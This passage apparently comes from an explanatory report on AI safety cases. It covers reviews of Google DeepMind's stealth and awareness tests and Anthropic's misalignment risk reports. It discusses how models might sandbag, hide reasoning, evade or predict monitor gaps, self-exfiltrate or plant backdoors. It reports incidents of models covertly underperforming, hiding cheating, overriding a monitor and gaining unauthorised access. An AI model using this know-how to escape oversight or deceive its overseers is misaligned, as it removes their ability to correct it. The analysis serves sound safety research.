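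| Stealth: oversight pattern | Take advantage of a pattern in its oversight | Weak, because other explanations fit the results about as well |
| Stealth: decision sabotage | Steer a person's decision without the person noticing | Weak, because it tests persuasion more than stealth |
| Awareness: nine tests | Realise that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file | Nine versions of one test |
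| Awareness: two tests | Repair a broken tool; get information from logs | One separate ability each |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at covering its tracks and evading the classifier, scored below the human comparison group on stealth, and failed many of the awareness tests. In decision sabotage tests, however, models swayed people's decisions without being detected in 35% to 56% of cases.

Phuong and colleagues listed many *defeaters* in their own safety case, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. For example, an AI model might act too fast for its overseers, have more opportunities than an employee, or write code that people can't understand. They also warned that the human scores were few and noisy, and called their pass marks "somewhat arbitrary". They still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

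### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and this reading raised many of the doubts they later developed. They then checked the scope and logic of the argument, drew up their own list of pathways to harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

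The reviewers had trouble working out what the case claimed. The claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text is mostly about scheming. The case has no definition of severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail.

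They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or meant it as research. They judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, which are demanding if it was only research. They praised its reasoning as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model.

### Whether the abilities are necessary

To challenge the first premise, the reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had not required unusual stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a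 change made through a privileged channel, even though nobody was hiding anything.

One of the case's supporting claims, that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", is false as worded, and CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample to it. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Accidents also count against the broad claim in the diagram, since a misaligned model could cause a disaster by mistake.

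Accidents are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming. A saboteur has to find a change that will do the intended damage and get it past people who would react if they understood its purpose. An accident requires neither. Companies make so many routine changes that one occasionally goes badly wrong. The CrowdStrike failure therefore shows that a disastrous change can get through, but not that someone could get one through at will.

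Even so, the accidents weaken the claim that a saboteur would need to be as stealthy as the best humans. The damage happened within minutes or hours, so a saboteur in the same position would have had to hide its intentions only until the change went live. It might also have passed the damage off as an honest mistake. It would still have needed to conceal what it was doing, but perhaps no better than an ordinary dishonest employee can.

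The reviewers briefly mention another case that seems more relevant. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders, working under ordinary oversight, deliberately hid unauthorised trades. A defender of the safety case could answer that the trader was exceptionally good at concealment, in which case the example supports the premise.

Their best objection to the scheming claim is that a model's surroundings may supply the abilities it lacks. This objection doesn't depend on past disasters. The model's instructions or stored memory may include where it is running and who is watching, and the software that manages an agent may chain together steps that each look harmless. A stealthy model that couldn't work out its situation on its own might then have enough information to do harm. A model that understands its situation but has little stealth might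 instead persuade staff to relax their oversight.

If either ability could be enough, the developer has to show that the model lacks both. With the same 95% confidence in each, the chance that both are missing is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The doubt is now 9.75%, which is 39 times the 0.25% when harm requires both abilities, even though the test results are the same.

Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review reports no rebuttal. The reviewers understood that the claim was worded broadly on purpose, because Phuong and colleagues had assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That makes the argument depend more on the comparison with employees. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" in support of this comparison, but the reviewers found only a short analogy.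 The closest thing to a reply is the original list of defeaters, where Phuong and colleagues acknowledge several differences between AI models and employees but do not resolve them.

### What the tests support

For the second premise, the reviewers used the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio but graded the support for each claim in words. They thought any numbers would be highly subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to treat as independent.

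| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

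The evidence moderately supports claims about how the model did on the tests, but only weakly supports claims about what it can do in use. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, but the language model is only one of eleven components in the reviewers' diagram of a working deployment, which also includes memory, tools, monitors and human approval. Most of the awareness tests also lasted a single session, so they could not detect a model that learns about its situation over weeks of work.

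A model might also fail the awareness tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. This is less damaging than it looks for Gemini 2.5 Pro as it stood, since a model too clumsy to edit a configuration file would probably struggle to sabotage a company. But clumsiness is a weak basis for a safety argument, because better tools might remove it without any change to the model, and the tests would not have shown that the model already had the awareness.

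Google DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging either, and a model that could sandbag would already have some of the abilities the tests were meant to detect. Sandbagging could affect both halves of the second premise at once. If there is a 2% chance that the model has both abilities and hid them, the doubt about that premise is at least 2%, not 0.25%.

The reviewers go further and argue that behavioural tests alone could never justify a deployment this critical. Engineers of the most dangerous systems typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and by the rule of three, showing this would take three billion trials without a failure. The comparison is loose, because a missing ability is not a random fault that turns up once in many runs. More practically, the reviewers suggest adding other kinds of evidence, such as records of how the company controls changes to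 the model and whether anyone could have tampered with the tests.

### Reusing the case at a robot company

In August 2026, some of the same people tried to apply the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people and which wants to use an AI coding agent to write their software. The team played the roles involved in deciding whether to use the agent, and treated Google DeepMind's argument as a ready-made component, much as a carmaker might use a brake supplier's safety case.

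The component did not fit unchanged, so Barrett and colleagues withdrew the inherited premise about oversight and developed a separate argument about oversight of the agent's code. This makes sense, because RobotCorp can't infer anything about its own oversight from how Google DeepMind oversees its staff and models. The new argument included a claim about taking the agent down, which raised three timing problems. Staff need time to respond after they detect something. The agent's abilities may grow during the period the case covers. Some of its code will also already be in robots that the company has shipped, and switching off the agent won't affect that code.

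With these changes, the case depends partly on how well people check code, so it is no longer purely an inability argument. The April reviewers had already noticed that the original mixed claims about inability with claims about code checking.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that companies buying AI models would benefit from component safety cases, but that frontier developers don't provide them. They also found that an attack on the assurance tools could be a path to harm. The trial shows that outsiders can rework such a case. It is weaker evidence that a real company would rework one well, since RobotCorp is fictional and Barrett led both the review and the trial.

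### When the model gains the ability

Developers also work to give models the missing ability. The reviewers point out that situational awareness makes a model a better agent, and that stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want. A safety case based on a missing ability therefore needs to include the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

A rough formula shows what that depends on. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every d months, and the harm requires k times as much of it as the model has now. The argument then lasts for

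d × log₂ k months

If the ability doubles every four months and the harm needs four times the present level, the developer has eight months. If the assessors have overestimated the requirement and twice the present level is enough, it has four. (These figures are invented, and few abilities have such a convenient scale.)

In cybersecurity, this argument no longer works for the strongest models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is a template for arguing that a model lacks the abilities needed for serious cyberattacks. Like the inability argument for the backdoor, it relies on the model failing stand-in tasks. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on that network.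 No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

UK AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The missing safeguards don't matter here, because an inability argument has to hold without them. The models might do worse against a well-defended company because of the other two conditions, but a developer who makes this point has to rely on the strength of the defence, since it can no longer argue that the model is unable to attack.

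### Automated research

Anthropic has made a similar argument about automating research. A model that could do research without people could speed up dangerous work, including the development of more capable AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. It argued that the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

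Anthropic's tests could no longer establish that Opus 4.6 lacked the necessary ability, because the model scored near the top of most of them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined in May 2026. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

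Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey's wording could have influenced people. In the survey, Anthropic described it as a main input to the company's decision, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

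METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. Those months of use provide good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have such evidence about a new model when deciding whether to release it.

METR also questioned whether full automation was necessary, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did with stealth. AI progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction and AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis. An argument that the model can't replace a researcher would not rule out that speedup.

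By June, METR had run into the same difficulty with its own tests as Anthropic had. METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR drew on the general trend in AI abilities, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make, such as concentrating on the wrong measures of success.

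#### A threshold for speed

Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026, kept the risk at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes this judgement as noticeably less confident than the previous one, because the best task-based tests had reached their limit. Assessors could learn little more from what a model failed to do, so they turned to measuring how much faster the company was progressing.

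Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model crosses it when AI abilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

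In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered the period up to October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

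Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

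Cotra also works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Overall progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling it through methods alone means finding improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding improvements in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that figure:

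(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra suggests about ten times, after allowing for improvements getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, which is close to Cotra's figure, but METR had doubted in May that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

These estimates support METR's objection in May. AI appears to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and one extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes puts near-full automation of the research at the end of 2027. Faster progress also means that other inability arguments stop holding sooner. If the ability in the earlier example doubled every two months instead of every four, the developer would have four months instead of eight.

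## Arguing from several imperfect barriers

When a developer can no longer show that its model is unable to cause a harm, it has to argue that the model is unlikely to try and that something would probably stop it. Anthropic has developed this kind of argument in a series of reports since October 2025. The reports concern *misalignment*, which roughly means a model acting on aims or reasoning that people would object to if they fully understood them. Anthropic doesn't treat any of its barriers as certain to work, so its argument depends heavily on whether they could fail together.

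### How the argument changed

| Date | Models | Main grounds for reassurance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unreliable at complex tasks, poor at hiding its reasoning, unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Good record of earlier models, reassuring tests, inability to undermine those tests | Very low, but not negligible |
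| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Unlikely to attempt harm, and unlikely to succeed | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Eight claims, linked by a formula | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the earliest version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the company might later have. Two of its three general claims were about what Opus 4 couldn't do. The model made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks even when told to. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that this was strong evidence against long, covert plans but weaker evidence against harm from a one-off action.

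Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 used inability more narrowly. It cited the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as part of the evidence that the model could not undermine the *alignment assessment*, Anthropic's tests of how the model behaves and what it seems to want. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which covered several kinds of risk, made the same claims about sabotage.

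Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview separated the chance that the model would attempt harm from the chance that an attempt would succeed. Lack of opportunity offered little protection, because staff used the model widely as an autonomous agent and it could attempt most of the harmful actions on Anthropic's list. Experience with earlier models was also weaker evidence than before, because ability had increased more since Opus 4.6 than between previous releases. Anthropic had deliberately tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to its training did not readily produce subtle misalignment. But it had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4, so it was unsure whether the result applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, and said that this standard of work would not be good enough for more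 capable models.

The August report covered Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### The eight pathways and the formula

Most of the harms in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* have two stages. A model with extensive access to an organisation's systems damages something now, and the damage makes a catastrophe more likely later, perhaps through a more powerful model. Anthropic lists eight ways this could begin:

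1. The model puts too little effort into safety research in general ("diffuse sandbagging").
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and runs independently ("self-exfiltration").
6. It sets up a lasting rogue deployment inside the company.
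7. It undermines research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The pilot included a ninth pathway, leaks that sabotage the developer. The April report covered only the first six pathways listed above, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview for general use.

The August report then divides the total risk into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

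Covered risk is the risk that unintended misalignment causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk is the risk that it causes harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI model deliberately introduced.

Anthropic divides covered risk again by type of misalignment. It calls misalignment *known* if there is reason to think it probably exists. *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a broad range of situations, so training or tests should reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for them to miss it. The formula is

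covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

and each of the three is

P(it exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm left unmitigated

| Part of the risk | Rating | Anthropic's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Known:** probability | High | Anthropic has seen examples |
| **Known:** expected harm | Low (Claim 2) | Models overreach to complete tasks, with no sign of hidden or catastrophic aims |
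| **Known:** share unmitigated | Low (Claim 5) | Monitors would probably catch repeated attempts |
| **Unknown pervasive:** probability | Very low (Claim 3) | Earlier models, experiments with deliberate misalignment, training checks, alignment tests |
| **Unknown pervasive:** expected harm | No rating | None |
| **Unknown pervasive:** share unmitigated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) | Limited covert abilities, though Anthropic isn't confident |
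| **Unknown context-dependent:** probability and expected harm | Low (Claim 4) | Weaker versions of the evidence for Claim 3, and the difficulty of carrying out a harmful plan |
| **Unknown context-dependent:** share unmitigated | Low (Claim 5) | As for known misalignment |
| **Uncovered risk** | Low (Claim 7) | Careful thought produced no other major pathways |
| **Engineered risk** | Low (Claim 8) | Hidden misalignment is hard to insert, and few people would want to cause a catastrophe |

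In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only if someone can measure its terms. Anthropic rates the terms in words, so nobody can multiply them to check the total. The formula still helps a reader see which terms matter most. For example, Anthropic gives no rating for the harm that unknown pervasive misalignment would do, and it has only modest confidence in its ability to limit that harm. The argument that the model is safe from this kind of misalignment therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the misalignment probably doesn't exist.

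### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, doesn't correspond to any term in the formula. Anthropic defines *covert capabilities* as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to assess and control its models. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping particular things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave.

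Most of the other claims rely on Claim 1, and Anthropic accepts that many of them would fail if it were false. Anthropic has seen models overreach but has found no sign that they hide more serious aims, which is reassuring only if it would have noticed them. The same condition applies to the clean record of earlier models and the results of the alignment tests. Claim 5 also depends on Claim 1, because a monitor can't catch an action that the model has disguised well enough.

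Strong covert capabilities would therefore be a common cause, like test recognition in the backdoor example. They would make unknown misalignment more likely and increase the share of harm that gets past the safeguards.

The evidence for Claim 1 has the same problem as Google DeepMind's stealth tests, because a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them. Anthropic also asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, and neither Mythos 5 nor Model 2 named the main ones Anthropic already knew about. The models may not have known about these weaknesses, but a model that planned to use one would have had good reason not to mention it.

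Evidence from outside the tests helps here. Agents in real incidents have left plenty of traces, and a model would need considerable skill to fake incompetence consistently across months of ordinary work. Mowshowitz has doubts about Anthropic's evidence but thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. He expects it to become less true with time. UK AISI's December results support that expectation, since newer models could do much more reasoning without writing it down.

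Anthropic's training may also have made the model's written reasoning less trustworthy. The company disclosed that the model's reward during training could depend on what it wrote in that reasoning. A model trained this way might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without becoming less inclined to misbehave.

### Repeated attempts and the monitors

Anthropic's argument that it would stop an attempt is clearest in Claim 5.1. This covers harm that the company could still reverse, from models working inside it, but excludes diffuse sandbagging. It has four steps:

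1. A model would have to make many attempts to cause catastrophic harm.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where monitors are looking.
3. The monitors would detect at least one.
4. Anthropic would then fix the problem before the harm became catastrophic.

This argument makes good use of weak monitors. Suppose a share m of attempts happens in monitored places, the monitors recognise a monitored attempt with probability d, and the model makes n independent attempts. Then

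P(at least one detected) = 1 − (1 − m × d)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a model's attempts happen in monitored places (m) and that each of those has a 30% chance of being detected (d). The chance of detecting a single attempt is then only 9%, but the chance of detecting at least one of 50 is 99%. If the harm needs only five attempts, the chance falls to 38%. It also falls if the model can tell where the monitors are. If only 2% of its attempts happen in monitored places, the chance of detecting at least one of 50 is just 26%.

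The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the quality of the monitors. A model that understood the consequences of getting caught might wait for one good opportunity. Mowshowitz expects such attempts to appear suddenly, possibly long after models gain the necessary ability, because a cautious model would avoid risky strategies until it judged that they would work. In April, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would do nothing suspicious for months to avoid detection, because some earlier model would probably have tried this strategy and failed visibly. This argument is reasonable while abilities grow gradually, but a large jump between models leaves fewer chances to see such a failure.

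Anthropic's monitors cover much of its agents' work but have gaps, and the company says a model that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some of them. A second stage of monitoring filters out false alarms so that staff can review what remains. On some tests, this stage also discarded most of the real problems. This matters less if it discards them at random, because a model that makes many attempts will still get caught, but a model that learned which attempts get discarded could keep repeating them.

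A METR staff member who attacked the monitoring found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, then changed his mind because it also means the known weaknesses were worse.

Incidents in Anthropic's own security tests suggest that detection can be slow. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during these tests. By the company's account, one such incident, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search for such cases missed one from January, which the company found in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Because these incidents happened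 in tests, they don't directly measure the chance of detection in the everyday internal work that Claim 5.1 covers. They do show that Anthropic can hold a record of an incident for months before anyone notices it, and that a determined search can find it.

Mowshowitz also questions whether detecting misalignment would lead anyone to fix it. Anthropic's models already misbehave in small ways that staff detect and tolerate, such as working around restrictions to finish a task. If dangerous misalignment looked similar, the monitors could flag it repeatedly without anyone realising that it was different. This seems to be the most serious objection to Claim 5.1, because better monitors would not solve it. Anthropic would need to decide in advance which kinds of behaviour should trigger an investigation, even if each case looks minor.

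#### Harms outside the chain

Claim 5.1 leaves out harms that Anthropic couldn't reverse. Anthropic thinks these would mainly come from self-exfiltration or a rogue internal deployment, and it argues separately that it would probably detect and limit both. Mowshowitz accepts that staff would probably notice a rogue deployment as large as the one Anthropic describes, but he isn't convinced that the company could reliably prevent future models from copying themselves out, or limit the damage afterwards. A model needs to copy itself out only once, so the higher chance of detection over repeated attempts doesn't help much unless earlier attempts fail and staff notice them.

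Diffuse sandbagging is difficult for the opposite reason, because it consists of many slightly worse pieces of work, none of which need look suspicious. Anthropic argues that the effect is unlikely to be catastrophic and that staff could catch it. Mowshowitz agrees that deliberate sandbagging would probably come to light in time, but thinks that weak effort from lack of motivation already happens to some extent and is harder to catch. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research, so the concern is not only theoretical, although that finding involved another company's model.

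Anthropic argues that harm from use outside the company is less likely because the relevant use is less common there and customers tend to give models less freedom. It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm.

### Misalignment that nobody has found

For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic has four lines of evidence, and it rates each separately:

| Evidence | How likely it makes unknown pervasive misalignment |
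|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments in which Anthropic designed training to cause misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| Checks on how it trained the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All four together (Claim 3) | Very unlikely |

Whether four moderate reasons justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means a 10% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 30% (Anthropic gives no such figures). If the four reasons are independent, multiplying their chances gives about 0.1%. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, we can conclude only that the chance is at most 10%, the figure for the strongest reason. The record of earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend heavily on Claim 1. If both failed, the remaining two reasons would give a 9% chance, even if those two were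 independent.

The training checks are useful because they look partly at the tasks rather than the model's behaviour. In April, Anthropic described searching its training tasks for ways to earn reward by cheating. It fixed many problems but missed some until after it had trained on them. It also looked for tasks that might teach a model to seek power, such as those where gaining resources or influence would help, and found none that worried it. For the August report, Anthropic ran a similar search using a Claude Mythos model. Mowshowitz likes this check but points out that it assumes each task works as intended. If a task is impossible, for instance, a model may learn to get around it in ways that no one could predict from the instructions.

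Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, only partly undermines the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that a dangerously misaligned model is more likely than a harmless one to behave differently when it recognises a test. This is the right comparison, and it can't be made from a figure for how much awareness affects ordinary models.

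#### Misalignment in particular contexts

Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, for which it has weaker versions of the same four lines of evidence. It also argues from inability again, saying that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, which it thinks current models can't yet do.

The division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment may make the problem look more manageable than it is. Mowshowitz points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or that it has a great deal to gain. Such a model would misbehave in the situations that matter even though it behaved well in every test.

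Anthropic saw something similar in a small experiment. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to earn reward by any means, including cheating. The resulting model cheated more on an impossible programming task, but considerably less when they described the task as a test for cheating, and it often explained that passing the test meant not cheating. When they warned it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor. Where nothing suggested a grader or a reward, it looked fairly well aligned. The experiment shows that a model can have a strong bad tendency and still do well on a test designed to find it, but not how often such behaviour arises by accident, since the researchers trained it deliberately.

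#### If it exists, would anything stop it?

Claim 6 is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm even from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects this because any such misalignment would already have escaped the company's training checks, tests and monitors despite appearing across many situations. That leaves little reason to expect the monitors to catch it in time.

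The objection follows from the product rule, because the share of harm left unmitigated has to be estimated on the assumption that the misalignment exists and that everyone has missed it so far. In that case, Claim 1 is probably false too. Safeguards that don't depend on noticing bad behaviour, such as the requirement that two people approve access to a model's weights, could still work. Anthropic concedes that this is a worst case and relies mainly on it being very unlikely.

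### Routes outside the eight

Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is sufficient. In effect, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully and that these are the best candidates it could find. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the similar claim that low risk on nine pathways meant low sabotage risk overall, and raised no significant problem with the reasoning.

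Mowshowitz disagrees, drawing an analogy with test sets in machine learning. Researchers test a model on examples it didn't see in training, because it may do well on familiar ones without having learned anything general. Anthropic has spent a year designing defences against these eight pathways, so its defences probably work better on them than on one nobody has considered. Low risk on the eight is therefore weak evidence about other pathways. Anthropic could get stronger evidence by asking outsiders to invent new pathways and checking how well the existing defences handle them.

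The report deliberately excludes honest mistakes and chooses not to treat cyberattacks as a separate category of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz thinks the focus on intentional harm is too narrow. He cites Nate Soares's example of a model that is careless when it starts other agents or trains a new model. The original model isn't misaligned, but the ones it creates may be. Anthropic's definitions partly address this criticism, because they include unintended harm if the reasoning behind it was misaligned. But they wouldn't count simple carelessness by the original model as misalignment, even if the results were just as bad.

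On engineered risk, Anthropic argues that inserting sophisticated misalignment without detection would be hard, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might secretly alter a model for a limited purpose and produce something much worse than they intended. The argument about motive also seems weaker when another AI model inserts the misalignment, because Anthropic includes AI models among those that could do this but reasons mainly about human self-interest.

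### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated covered risk "low" instead of "very low" because it was less certain than before, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the change reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence, and that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

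Uncertainty and evidence are hard to separate here, because an incident that makes a company less sure of its reasoning is also evidence about the risk. For example, a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models had reduced Anthropic's confidence that accidental misalignment would be obvious. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July test when it published the report, so Claim 2, about known misalignment, did not account for them.

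The formula also rules out a total of "very low". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic rates engineered risk as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts, even if covered risk were zero. The labels have no strict definitions, so Mowshowitz calls the final rating partly a matter of feel, and would lean towards "medium". Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments for a low rating and came away slightly less reassured than before.

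Anthropic lists four main ways it could be wrong:

- The models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

These are close to the critics' main objections, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But Mowshowitz complains that the company concedes such points without changing its conclusions. Moving from "very low" to "low" responds somewhat to this doubt, though without numbers nobody can tell whether the change is large enough. Three of the four would also make the alignment tests less reliable, so they shouldn't count as small, separate doubts.

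### What reviewers accepted

Anthropic also asked a copy of Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, to review the draft. The copy had access to internal documents, messages and code, and looked for anything the company had misrepresented, left out or redacted without good reason. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that the copy began by pointing out its conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, it raised the concern that training might have fitted the models too closely to the alignment tests. The copy's criticism is stronger evidence than its praise, because a misaligned model would have a motive to reassure the company.

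METR reviewed the pilot, the Opus 4.6 report and the August report. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating each time, though its reasons and its access varied a lot.

| Review | What METR could see | Overall view | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews | Risk is very low | A model could act on bad aims without reasoning about them in writing |
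| March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk is very low but not negligible | The alignment tests may miss problems |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Risk is probably low | The evidence can't confidently rule out misalignment |

In the 2025 review, METR agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. It had also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on. An early draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After both sides made revisions, three significant issues and nine minor ones remained.

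METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which might never appear in its written thoughts. METR also pointed out that a model might hide its abilities while it waited for a better chance at sabotage. It was disputing Anthropic's argument that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because a weak model would get less access and so fewer chances for sabotage. METR also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would overturn the conclusion. Anthropic later did this in part by stating that many claims would fail without Claim 1.

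By March 2026, METR had stronger doubts about the tests. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report (2026), it warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. It also found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR's confidence rested partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. There was no such evidence for Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic did try Model 2 in places with better controls before using it more widely within the company. Mowshowitz welcomes this precaution but notes that the review at that stage was much shorter than a full risk report and relied mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

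#### The October 2026 review

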